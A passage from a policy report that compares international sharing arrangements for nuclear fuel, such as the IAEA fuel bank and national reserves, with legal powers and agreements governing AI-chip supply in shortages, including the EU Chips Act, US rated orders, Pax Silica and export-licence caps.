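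The IAEA's fuel bank did not open until 2019. Negotiations with Kazakhstan over hosting it lasted almost three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. Allies could not expect to set up anything similar after a crisis had started.

### What the bank holds and what it charges

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country. That is enough to fill a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor once or partly refuel it three times. By Rauf's count, the market supplies more than 380 of these partial refuellings a year, so the bank could replace less than 1% of the annual supply. The uranium does not deteriorate, nor does it become outdated as stockpiled AI chips do when newer models are released.

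A state that takes uranium from the bank must pay the full cost of replacing it. The IAEA keeps its purchase prices secret to avoid moving the market, but it valued a similar Russian reserve of 120 tonnes at roughly $250 million, or about $2.1 million a tonne. At that price, a 30-tonne reload would cost about $63 million. If the price doubled during a crisis, the buyer would owe about $125 million, regardless of what the IAEA originally paid.

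This keeps the bank stocked and gives nobody a reason to use it as a cheap supplier. Like a country with an allocation right under the oil treaty, the buyer is guaranteed a seller but gets no help paying.

### Who qualifies

The IAEA lists five criteria:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant.
2. The state cannot obtain it on the market, from another government or by any other means.
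3. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which will also apply to the uranium from the bank.
4. The IAEA concluded in its latest safeguards report that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
5. The Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards problem in that state.

The director general decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed. The Board approved the criteria in advance, so it does not have to vote on each sale.

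Suppose country A has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and buys all its enriched uranium from country B. After a border dispute, B revokes the export licence. A must refuel in a year. Before turning to the bank, it has to try every other seller. If a company elsewhere offers uranium at twice the usual price, A probably has to accept, because the bank is for states that cannot get uranium, not those that find it too expensive.

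If nobody will sell, A applies to the director general, whose staff can check the three safeguards criteria from the IAEA's own records. A then signs a supply agreement, under which it may use the uranium only to make fuel for the reactor that has run short. A may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess the spent fuel or pass any of the material to another country unless the IAEA agrees, and may not use it for any military purpose. If A breaks these terms, the case can go to the United Nations Security Council.

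The plant in Kazakhstan prepares the cylinders and sends them by train only after A has paid. A becomes responsible for the uranium at the plant gate. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the rail route to St Petersburg, the nearest port for ocean-going ships, runs several thousand kilometres, much of it through Russia. Russia signed an agreement in 2015 to let the shipments through without interference. If B is Russia, A has to rely on Russia to honour that agreement while Russia is refusing to sell A its own uranium.

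After the cylinders arrive, a factory must still turn the uranium into oxide pellets, seal the pellets in metal tubes and bundle the tubes into assemblies that fit A's reactor. Harvey notes that none of the international guarantees covers this step. If B also made A's fuel assemblies, A could own 30 tonnes of enriched uranium and still have to shut down its reactor.

The safeguards criteria could also rule A out much earlier. If the Board is examining a suspicious laboratory elsewhere in the country, A gets no fuel for its power station, even if inspectors have never complained about the station itself.

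The criteria determine which states may buy, but they contain no formula for dividing the uranium when several qualify at once. If B had cut off five states with one reactor each, the bank would have enough for only three reloads, and the director general would have to choose among the five states or give each part of what it needed.

### Russia's reserve and the American one

Russia's reserve, at Angarsk in Siberia, is older and larger than the IAEA's. It holds 120 tonnes, and Russia pays for the uranium and its upkeep. The safeguards conditions and procedure are much the same, except that the director general asks Russia to release the uranium to the IAEA, which then sells it at the market price. Russia has agreed in advance to leave the decision to the IAEA. But the uranium stays on Russian soil until it is released, so a state that fears Russia in particular would find little reassurance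 in the reserve.

The American reserve leaves more to the discretion of the government that owns it. According to the Federal Register (2013), a foreign buyer must show that it cannot get uranium in time on the normal market, explain how it will obtain an American export licence, and describe any unresolved issues with the IAEA over its safeguards agreement. A committee of officials reviews the application and advises the Energy Secretary, who decides. An open safeguards issue would automatically disqualify a buyer from the reserve in Kazakhstan, but for the American reserve it is a matter for the committee to consider. The United States might therefore supply a friendly state that has such an issue, or refuse an unfriendly state that has none.

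Britain led work on a guarantee that needs no stockpile, and the Board approved it in 2011. The supplier's government promises not to block deliveries under an existing contract, and the director general confirms that the buyer meets the safeguards conditions. If the director general can no longer confirm this, the government must suspend the export licence and may ask for the uranium back.

The promise has a large exception. Under the model agreement that the IAEA circulated, a supplier may revoke the licence if its "published export licensing standards" require it, and these include its own laws. A law like the one Congress passed in 1978 would presumably qualify. Harvey observes that no court could punish a supplier for breaking its promise, but argues that the supplier would at least be open to the charge of acting for political reasons. That charge is a modest deterrent and would probably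 have little effect in a serious dispute.

| | Uranium or promise | Who decides | Safeguards problem before the IAEA Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan | IAEA director general | Rules the buyer out |
| Russian reserve | 120 tonnes at Angarsk | IAEA director general | May rule the buyer out |
| American reserve | Stock in South Carolina | US Energy Secretary | Officials weigh it |
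| British-led guarantee | No stock; a promised export licence | Supplier's government, after IAEA confirmation | Suspends the licence |

### Cooperation agreements and consent rights

Emergency reserves matter less in practice than the agreements that govern ordinary trade. The United States generally exports reactor fuel and major reactor equipment only to countries that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. The conditions in these agreements still apply after the sale. The buyer must use the material peacefully, and usually needs American consent to enrich it, reprocess it or send it to a third country.

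Similar conditions apply to uranium that the United States buys. American officials call such material "obligated" and must keep it out of weapons programmes. The last American plant able to enrich uranium free of foreign obligations closed in 2013, and the government has since relied on existing stocks for its military needs. GAO reports that those stocks should last until the 2040s, and that the three projects planned for the longer term could cost about $140 billion through 2105. The United States faces this expense partly because it respects the conditions other countries have attached to their uranium and technology, which is good evidence that a powerful state can take such conditions seriously.

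But consent rights would cause trouble in an emergency reserve. When the IAEA was planning its bank, some suppliers wanted a say over where their uranium went. The agency's staff objected, since a supplier that could veto a sale could also leave the buyer without fuel. Rauf argued that the IAEA should buy only from sources willing to give up that right.

Bilateral agreements can also allow exceptions that the bank's criteria do not. India has nuclear weapons, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has only some of its reactors under safeguards, so it could not buy from the bank. The United States nevertheless signed a cooperation agreement with India in 2008, after India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities. The agreement brought more of India's reactors under inspection than a refusal would have. It also showed other countries that an important enough partner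 can negotiate its own terms.

### Has the bank made any difference?

The IAEA still describes the stock as 90 tonnes, the amount World Nuclear News reported in *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). This suggests that the bank has never sold any, although it could have sold some and restocked. The American reserve had received one application by May 2024, which the applicant withdrew before officials acted on it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024).

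An unused reserve may still be useful, as fire insurance is in a year without fires. So far, the market has coped without it. The U.S. Department of Energy says there has never been a complete disruption, by which it means that no supplier anywhere could deliver. That is a very demanding trigger. It is also unclear how much the reserves would help in a large disruption. Congress banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium in 2024, and GAO warns that supply may struggle to keep up with rising demand. Losing a major supplier would affect far more reactors than 90 tonnes could keep running.

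The bank was also meant to persuade countries not to enrich uranium themselves, but there is no clear case of it doing so. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, a year before the Board approved the bank. Iran, whose programme had done much to revive the idea of a fuel bank, kept enriching. In June 2026 negotiators were still discussing what to do with Iran's uranium, and Kazakhstan had been suggested as a possible custodian, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*.

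The bank may have had some unseen influence, because a government that quietly decides against an enrichment plant leaves little evidence of its reasons. Harvey expected the bank to reassure countries that only wanted electricity, but to have no influence over those that wanted prestige or the ability to make a bomb. That still seems right, but suppliers worry most about the second group.

### The right to enrich

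Many developing countries distrusted the effort to guarantee fuel supplies. In 2010 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 countries, objected to using "alleged 'sensitivity'" as a reason to discourage peaceful nuclear work. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology. These countries feared that guaranteed fuel would become an argument for denying them enrichment, so that they would have to keep buying fuel from countries that kept their own enrichment plants.

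They had grounds for suspicion. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that some early proposals would have required buyers to give up enrichment. The plan the Board approved dropped this requirement. It states that a country's right to buy from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to its own fuel cycle, and a country with an enrichment plant may apply like any other.

Nearly all the countries concerned had already accepted comprehensive safeguards under the treaty, so the bank's conditions added very little to their obligations, which answers the legal objection. The political objection is harder to dismiss, because suppliers can still point to the bank whenever a country says it needs its own plant. But they could make much the same argument by pointing to a well-supplied market.

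The concession won over few of the strongest opponents. Eight countries had voted against the Russian reserve in 2009. When the Board voted on the IAEA's bank a year later, three of the eight had left the Board, four abstained and Pakistan was absent. The plan passed with 28 votes in favour and none against.

### Why the condition is workable

A country can find out today whether it would qualify for the fuel bank and which obligations it would have to keep, because the criteria and the model supply agreement already exist. India had no such assurance when the US Congress changed the rules for Tarapur. Even a reasonable condition looks like blackmail if suppliers invent it during a crisis.

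The safeguards criteria are also mostly factual. The agreement must be in force, and the latest report must contain the required conclusion. The director general needs more judgement to decide whether circumstances are exceptional and whether a state has really tried every other seller. The Board's agenda is the most political part. Harvey argues that a majority of the Board could reject a false accusation, which gives some protection to a country with friends there. An unpopular country might wait a long time to be cleared, and it could not buy from the bank in the meantime.

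The fuel bank's greatest advantage is that it relies on inspections that already take place. The IAEA checks nuclear material every year because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it, and would do so without the bank. When a state requests fuel, the director general can use conclusions that the agency reached before anyone had a reason to dispute them. If inspections began only after a cut-off, a reactor could run out of fuel before they finished.

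The condition is easy to check partly because it covers only the material a state has declared. A state that meets it could still have a secret plant. Inspectors have a better chance of finding one under the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives them wider access. Britain's original proposal would have required the protocol, but the Board's version did not, because the protocol is optional and countries such as Egypt refused to be pushed into it. Requiring it would have given more assurance, but fewer countries would have qualified.

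Suppliers also keep some leverage over a buyer after delivery. They would have trouble recovering uranium already inside a reactor, but the reactor will need more fuel within a year or two, and they can refuse to provide it. A supplier of AI chips has less of this leverage, because a chip can work for years without another delivery.

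## Chips today: what governments may do in a shortage

The fuel bank had rules before anyone needed its uranium, but in a chip shortage governments would have to start with their own laws. These laws let them question companies, move some orders ahead of others and, in the United States, divide a scarce product among its users. Legislators wrote them to protect their own countries' armies, hospitals and factories, so an ally benefits only if the government using them decides to help it.

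Governments have had two recent chances to use such powers. Carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, and in 2025 a dispute over the Dutch company Nexperia cut off supplies of the simple components that go into almost every car. In both cases supply recovered mainly through negotiation and ordinary business decisions.

### Europe's crisis stage

The EU Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, provides emergency powers as well as subsidies. Under Article 23, there is a semiconductor crisis only when serious disruption is causing significant shortages of chips or the materials for them, and those shortages are keeping essential products from critical sectors, with serious harm to society, the economy or security. The critical sectors include energy, health, defence and digital infrastructure. The Act sets no percentage like the oil treaty's 7%, so officials have to judge whether a shortage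 is bad enough.

A crisis is declared in three steps:

1. The Commission, the EU's executive, assesses the shortage with the European Semiconductor Board, a body of national officials.
2. If it finds solid evidence of a crisis, it may propose that the Council, where national ministers sit, activate the crisis stage.
3. The Council votes by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The crisis stage then lasts for up to twelve months, and the Council can extend it.

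Unlike oil sharing, the crisis stage does not begin until governments vote in favour, and four large states could block the vote.

Once the crisis stage begins, the Commission can use three powers. It can demand information from chip companies about their production capacity and current disruptions, and fine them up to €300,000 for false answers. It can issue priority orders, which a factory must fill at a fair and reasonable price before its other orders. And if at least two member states ask, it can buy chips on their behalf.

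The priority orders apply mainly to factories with a special status under the Act and to companies that accepted the possibility of such orders in return for public money. A company can object if it lacks the capacity or the order would cause it particular hardship. If it ignores a valid order, it faces penalties of up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day of delay.

None of this would produce many AI chips, because TSMC makes almost all the leading ones outside Europe. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, the most obvious candidate for priority orders, is designed to make older types of chip for cars and industry. Joint purchasing might help more, since a single European buyer would have more bargaining power with Nvidia than 27 separate ones, although it would still have to join a long queue.

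The Act covers chips and their inputs, but not computing time. If Europe lost its data centres, the Commission could not use these powers to obtain time on machines elsewhere.

The Commission consulted on revising the Chips Act in autumn 2025 and included a revision, known as Chips Act 2.0, in its 2026 work programme. The 2023 powers apply until a revision becomes law. A new Act could make more European factories subject to priority orders, but it could not give the Commission authority over a factory in Taiwan.

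### Rated orders in the United States

The American powers are older and stronger. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Section 101 lets the President require companies to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of others. Under Commerce Department rules, these are rated orders. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year, most of them routine.

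Rated orders are either DX or DO. DX orders, reserved for a few programmes of the highest importance, go ahead of DO orders, which go ahead of unrated ones. Suppose an American company has promised a cloud provider all 10,000 AI chips it will deliver in March, and the Defense Department then places a DO order for 2,000. The company must accept the order if it normally sells such chips and can meet the date, and the cloud provider then gets 8,000. Under Section 707, the provider cannot win damages for the missing 2,000, because the company was complying with the Act.

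The company must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for chips leads to rated orders for their memory and packaging. A rating is binding only within American jurisdiction, so it covers Nvidia in California and TSMC's factory in Arizona but not TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea.

Like the priority ratings of 1942, rated orders do not limit how much the customers at the front of the queue can ask for. The Act's second power, allocation, addresses this by letting the government tell a company to reserve part of its capacity, order it to start or stop a particular activity, or cap the quantity that may go to a given use. Allocation covers "materials, services, and facilities", which seems broad enough to include time on installed compute as well as new chips.

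Congress requires the President to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. Governments have hardly used allocation since the Cold War.

The best-known recent use restricted exports. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) allocated five kinds of protective equipment, including respirators and surgical gloves, for domestic use. Customs officers could then hold shipments leaving the country. Days earlier, 3M had disclosed that the administration wanted it to stop sending respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly, warning of humanitarian consequences. It then agreed to bring 166.5 million respirators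 into the United States over three months, mostly from its factories in China, and kept supplying Canada. FEMA exempted shipments to Canada and Mexico later that month.

Canada is as close an ally as the United States has, yet it kept its supply largely because a company resisted and had factories elsewhere. A country that relies on American AI chips should probably expect its supply to be questioned in the first weeks of a shortage, and it could not count on Nvidia having a spare source in another country.

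Most of the Act is also temporary. An extension passed in 2018 ran to 30 September 2025, and since then the powers over priorities and allocation have depended on further extensions by Congress. Congress let them lapse in October 1990, during the military build-up to the Gulf War. Officials then relied on other laws that allow priority for military orders, but those laws would do little for a civilian data centre.

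### How an ally asks for priority

Foreign governments can benefit from rated orders too. The Act defines national defence to include military or critical infrastructure assistance to a foreign nation, and the Defense Department has signed security-of-supply arrangements with allied defence ministries. India became the eighteenth partner in August 2024. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands were already partners, but Taiwan was not.

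Suppose the Dutch defence ministry has ordered 500 chips from an American company, which now expects to deliver them six months late:

1. The ministry asks the Defense Department for help and explains why it needs the chips.
2. American officials decide whether the request serves US national defence.
3. If they agree, they authorise a rating, and the company has to move the Dutch order ahead of its unrated business.

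The United States can make similar requests in return. Most partners have no equivalent of the Defense Production Act, so they rely on companies that have voluntarily agreed to give American defence orders priority.

These arrangements are useful when a fighter aircraft needs a missing part, but they aren't legally binding, and neither side promises any quantity. They mainly cover military procurement, so a hospital or bank that had lost its computing would have to seek help as critical infrastructure assistance, outside the usual channel between defence ministries. An American order with the same rating can also come first. When two DO orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date takes priority. If the dates are the same, the one the company received first takes priority.

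### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The shortage that began with carmakers' cancelled orders grew worse in early 2021. In February a winter storm shut chip factories in Texas, and in March a fire damaged a Japanese factory owned by Renesas, a leading maker of car chips. Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles that year than they had planned.

No government had a law that could move chips from one country's industry to another's, so several appealed to TSMC. In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, asking for help. Wang spoke to TSMC and, around the same time, asked Germany to help Taiwan get COVID-19 vaccines. In May the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, acknowledged that the administration was pressing Taiwan and TSMC to put American carmakers first.

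TSMC raised its output of microcontrollers, the small processors that control functions such as braking, to 60% above its 2020 level. It could not put American and German carmakers first at the same time, and no agreement set how much of the increase each should get.

Japan's response was more practical. The government asked equipment makers to help Renesas replace equipment destroyed in the fire at its factory, and carmakers and suppliers sent workers to the site. Limited production resumed within a month. Repairing the factory was easier to agree on than dividing its output, because the repair helped every customer.

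The United States considered the Defense Production Act but did not use it to move chips to carmakers. Instead, in September, the Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain to report their stocks, orders and bottlenecks. The request was voluntary, but Raimondo warned that the government could compel companies to answer if they did not. South Korean and Taiwanese firms worried about revealing customers' secrets, and some left out customer details. The more than 150 responses showed that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

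The finding was valuable, but it was published in January 2022, a year after the first factories stopped. Officials applying a sharing rule need such figures at the start of a shortage, because they cannot tell who has lost most without them.

Rated orders would have been hard to justify for ordinary cars, and they could not have applied to the Taiwanese factories where much of the shortage lay. They might also have worsened shortages for makers of medical devices and industrial equipment, which wanted some of the same chips. Supply improved through 2022 and 2023 as factories expanded and demand for phones and computers weakened. The EU had no emergency chip law at the time, and the Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, partly in response to the shortage.

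### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company. It sells enormous numbers of diodes, transistors and other simple components, often for a few cents each. It made many of the wafers in Hamburg, then sent about 70% of its European-made chips to Dongguan in southern China for packaging.

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a firm on its blacklist. This covered Nexperia, because its owner, Wingtech, was on the list. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never invoked. It let him block or reverse company decisions that might endanger European supply. Karremans said he feared that Nexperia's leadership was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court separately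 suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred control of nearly all the company's shares.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers had little stock and could not quickly switch to other parts, because they have to test even a cheap component before putting it in a car. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Late in October, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid for them.

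Supply resumed because the United States and China struck a bargain, though neither government owned or hosted the company's headquarters. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and China began to exempt civilian shipments from the ban. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November. The court's measures and the quarrel between the company's Dutch and Chinese sides remained, so carmakers still had reason to worry about wafer supplies.

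| | Car chips, 2021 | Nexperia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Cancelled orders, then surging demand; storm and fire | Dispute over control of the company; Chinese export ban |
| Power used | Voluntary American survey, backed by a threat | Dutch law of 1952; American and Chinese export rules |
| Power left unused | American rated orders and allocation for carmakers | EU crisis stage |
| How supply recovered | More output, weaker demand | American–Chinese bargain and Chinese exemptions |

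The EU never activated its crisis stage. It might have struggled to show serious harm to a critical sector while most car factories were still running. Even if it had succeeded, a priority order to Hamburg would have produced more wafers but no more finished chips. Mandatory information requests could have helped officials learn which carmakers were closest to halting production, but the Commission can also ask companies to provide figures voluntarily.

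The Dutch case also shows the risk of acting before consulting. Karremans wanted to protect supply, but within a week he had helped cause a shortage in other countries. His concerns about the company may still have been justified. But the Netherlands had legal control of the headquarters, while China had physical control of the packaging, and Europe's carmakers needed both. AI chips can have the same weakness. The first advanced Nvidia chips that TSMC made in Arizona in 2025 had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

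### The Indo-Pacific crisis network

The supply chain agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, an American initiative, is a treaty that deals directly with supply emergencies. It came into force in February 2024, and its fourteen members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and Singapore. It set up a Crisis Response Network of senior officials, with South Korea as its first chair.

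Under the agreement, a member facing a disruption can call an emergency meeting and tell the others what it lacks. They can then look for ways to help, such as finding other suppliers, speeding up customs checks, arranging transport or buying together. The agreement does not require members to give anything up or entitle them to supplies. If two members disagree about whether one has kept its promises, they consult each other.

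A network like this would have been useful in 2021, when governments spent months finding out who was short of what. Officials who already know one another can also find spare shipments faster. The network would be less useful in a blockade of Taiwan, when every member would be short at once and have little to offer. Two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, are not members.

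### Pax Silica

The State Department launched a more ambitious project, Pax Silica, in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes its aim as building a coalition to compete with China over the supply chains behind AI. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December.

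*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is short and general. The signatories support joint work on chips, minerals, energy and data centres, and want to reduce "excessive dependencies". They come closest to a commitment to share when they say they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the technologies shaping the AI economy. They do not say what would trigger sharing, how much each country would receive, or what would happen in a shortage.

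Membership grew quickly, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute. By then, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. The Netherlands and Germany announced in June that they were joining. The Commission signed for the EU the same month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

France was sceptical of Pax Silica and described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays Euronews reporting. The article also reports that the Commission confirmed the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Europe controls the lithography bottleneck through ASML, but its lack of a common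 chip policy weakens its bargaining power. A European government that wanted guaranteed chips in return for lithography machines would have had the most leverage before it joined.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the common criticisms of the initiative: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. But Bean defends it as the best-placed group of its kind. With Taiwan, which Bean counts as a participant, it includes more of the important suppliers than the Indo-Pacific agreement does.

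### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives details from the State Department's announcement, which described the coalition as now having "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

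The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of asset. One is sensitive technology, including materials, components and manufacturing know-how that a hostile state could use for military or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in major parts of the economy
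- supply chain cooperation
- secure hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI

This account describes no duty to share supply in a shortage. The signatories recognise that diversified supply chains help countries keep access to critical technology, and they want access to be "mutually beneficial", but neither idea determines how many chips a country would get. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration also imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Its emphasis is on keeping technology away from adversaries rather than dividing it among allies.

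The supply chain working group would be the natural place to negotiate a sharing rule, but it would not include some important countries. Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among the ten signatories. The Netherlands was expected to join the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

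Funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also found that the declaration did not specify how governments would carry out their commitments. Even the full $250 million would be small compared with the cost of AI infrastructure, since Anthropic pays five times as much each month to lease a single data centre.

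### Two priority orders for one factory

None of these agreements settles what happens when two allies use their domestic powers on the same supplier. Suppose an American company owns a chip factory in Germany that can make 10,000 wafers a month. During a shortage, the US Defense Department places a rated order with the parent company for 7,000 wafers a month, which only the German factory can make. The European Commission activates the crisis stage and orders 6,000 a month from the same factory for hospitals and power companies. Together, the orders exceed the factory's capacity by 3,000 wafers a month.

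| Wafers a month | United States | EU | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 7,000 | 6,000 | – |
| American order first | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| European order first | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Divided in proportion to the orders | 5,385 | 4,615 | 0 |

The American rule about delivery dates covers only American rated orders, so it doesn't determine whether an American or a European order comes first. Under EU law, a priority order takes precedence over the factory's other obligations under private contracts or public law. The EU's Chips Act also requires a company established in the EU to tell the Commission if it receives a foreign priority order. If critical sectors would suffer significantly, the Commission may impose its own order, even on a company that took no subsidy. The Commission can therefore answer an American order with a competing one, which makes a conflict between the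 two more likely.

Each law protects the company from some claims for broken contracts, but neither protects it from the other government. With an annual turnover of €7.3 billion, or €20 million a day, it would face penalties of up to €300,000 for each working day it delayed the European order. Wilfully breaking the American rules can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for such a company, but its executives would fear prison and the loss of government business. Their decision might depend more on where they live than on which patients or soldiers need the chips.

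World trade law comes closest to a common principle for sharing scarce goods. Under Article XX(j) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government may take measures the agreement otherwise forbids to obtain or distribute products in short supply, provided it respects the principle that all members are entitled to "an equitable share of the international supply". The article contains no formula for that share, and a government can also invoke the agreement's exception for essential security. A dispute would take far longer to resolve than most shortages last, and the World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

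Officials in Washington and Brussels would have to agree on a split by telephone. They would probably manage it for one factory, as British and American officials did for shellac. With hundreds of factories and a dozen governments placing orders, they would need a rule agreed in advance. The simplest rule is to divide the wafers in proportion to the orders, as in the last row of the table, but this rewards whichever government asks for more. If the United States raised its order to 14,000 wafers, its share would rise from 5,385 to 7,000, even though its needs had not changed.

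## US export licences: who may buy AI chips, and on what conditions

Unlike rated orders, American export controls can bind TSMC in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over chips made with American technology, including TSMC's AI chips. In October 2022 it used that authority to stop China from buying the most advanced chips. A year later it extended licence requirements to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia that might pass chips on to China.

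By 2025 US officials were also deciding how many chips friendly countries could have and what those countries had to promise in return. Export controls were meant mainly to keep chips from rivals, but they had become a way to divide them among states. They still fall well short of a sharing rule, because a licence permits a sale but doesn't require anyone to make it. The conditions have mostly concerned smuggling, security and investment, and none of the published ones deals with the safety of the AI systems that buyers build.

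### Three groups of countries

The most systematic attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, published it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted the world into three groups:

1. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies could generally buy chips without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing to train the most advanced models.
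2. Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The bureau would normally refuse them.
3. Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Buyers could usually get a licence until their country reached a cap.

The bureau measured chips by "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Each country in the third group could have up to 790 million points of licensed chips installed through 2027. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted, so buyers could replace them. The bureau planned to publish a running total for every country.

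India and Iceland had the same cap because the bureau had not considered past purchases, population or need. It wanted to leave each country enough compute for ordinary commercial work and for models somewhat behind the best, while keeping the largest training clusters in the United States and the first group of countries.

Small orders and purchases by "validated end users" fell outside the cap. Any single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million points a year without a licence, which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) converts to about 1,700 H100s. Validated end users were data-centre companies that had accepted American security standards and passed a review by several government departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists requirements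 for them on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including the standard that American agencies apply to their most sensitive cloud services.

### What a capped country could have bought

Suppose country A is in the third group. Under Carnegie's conversion, an H100 is worth about 15,800 points, so the national cap of 790 million points allowed roughly 50,000 chips. The bureau could double the cap if A's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. A validated local company had its own limit, which rose every quarter until it reached 5,064 million points in 2027.

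| Arrangement | H100s in country A by the end of 2027 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| National cap | 50,000 | A licence for each purchase |
| National cap with a government agreement | 100,000 | The government promises to protect the chips |
| One validated local company | 320,000 more | The company meets the security standards |
| One validated American company that owns a million H100s | 70,000 more | The same standards, and limits on where it puts its chips |

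Without any agreement, A could have bought 50,000 H100s over three years, about 0.3% of the stock that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. With a government agreement and one validated local company, it could have had 420,000. A newer chip with twice the H100's score would have counted as two H100s against each limit.

By signing, the government could therefore gain access to 50,000 chips, while one company could gain access to more than six times as many by accepting the security standards. The bureau set the company limits about a year behind the cluster size it thought the leading models would need, so even a fully trusted buyer in A would have stayed one generation behind.

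The last row of the table comes from a different kind of limit. A validated American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the first group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A could host these machines but would not own them.

The exemption for small orders made the national cap looser than it looked. Ten organisations in A that used the exemption in full could have bought 51,000 H100s in three years, slightly more than the entire cap. Carnegie noted that one buyer could also set up several shell companies and claim the exemption for each. It suggested cutting the threshold to about 300 chips and doubling it each year for three years as chips improved.

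### Why the United States dropped the rule

The caps never constrained anyone, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

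American companies wanted to sell more chips abroad, and several partners, including India and Israel, complained about their place in the third group. The rule also divided the European Union, since a French company could buy freely while a Polish or Portuguese one faced a cap. The Commerce Department later called the framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

A week before the rule's compliance date, Carnegie agreed with much of the partners' complaint but wanted to keep the three groups. It proposed admitting the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland to the first group, raising India's cap, and telling other countries openly that they could earn promotion. The bureau's rule had offered a higher cap to countries that signed an agreement, but it had not mentioned any way to move up a group, so those countries would have stayed in the third group.

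The promised replacement did not come that year. The bureau formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, and for the eighteen months before that, exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

### Deals with the Gulf states

The administration turned to deals with individual governments. It could start with the Gulf because buyers there had needed licences since 2023, a requirement that did not depend on the Diffusion Rule.

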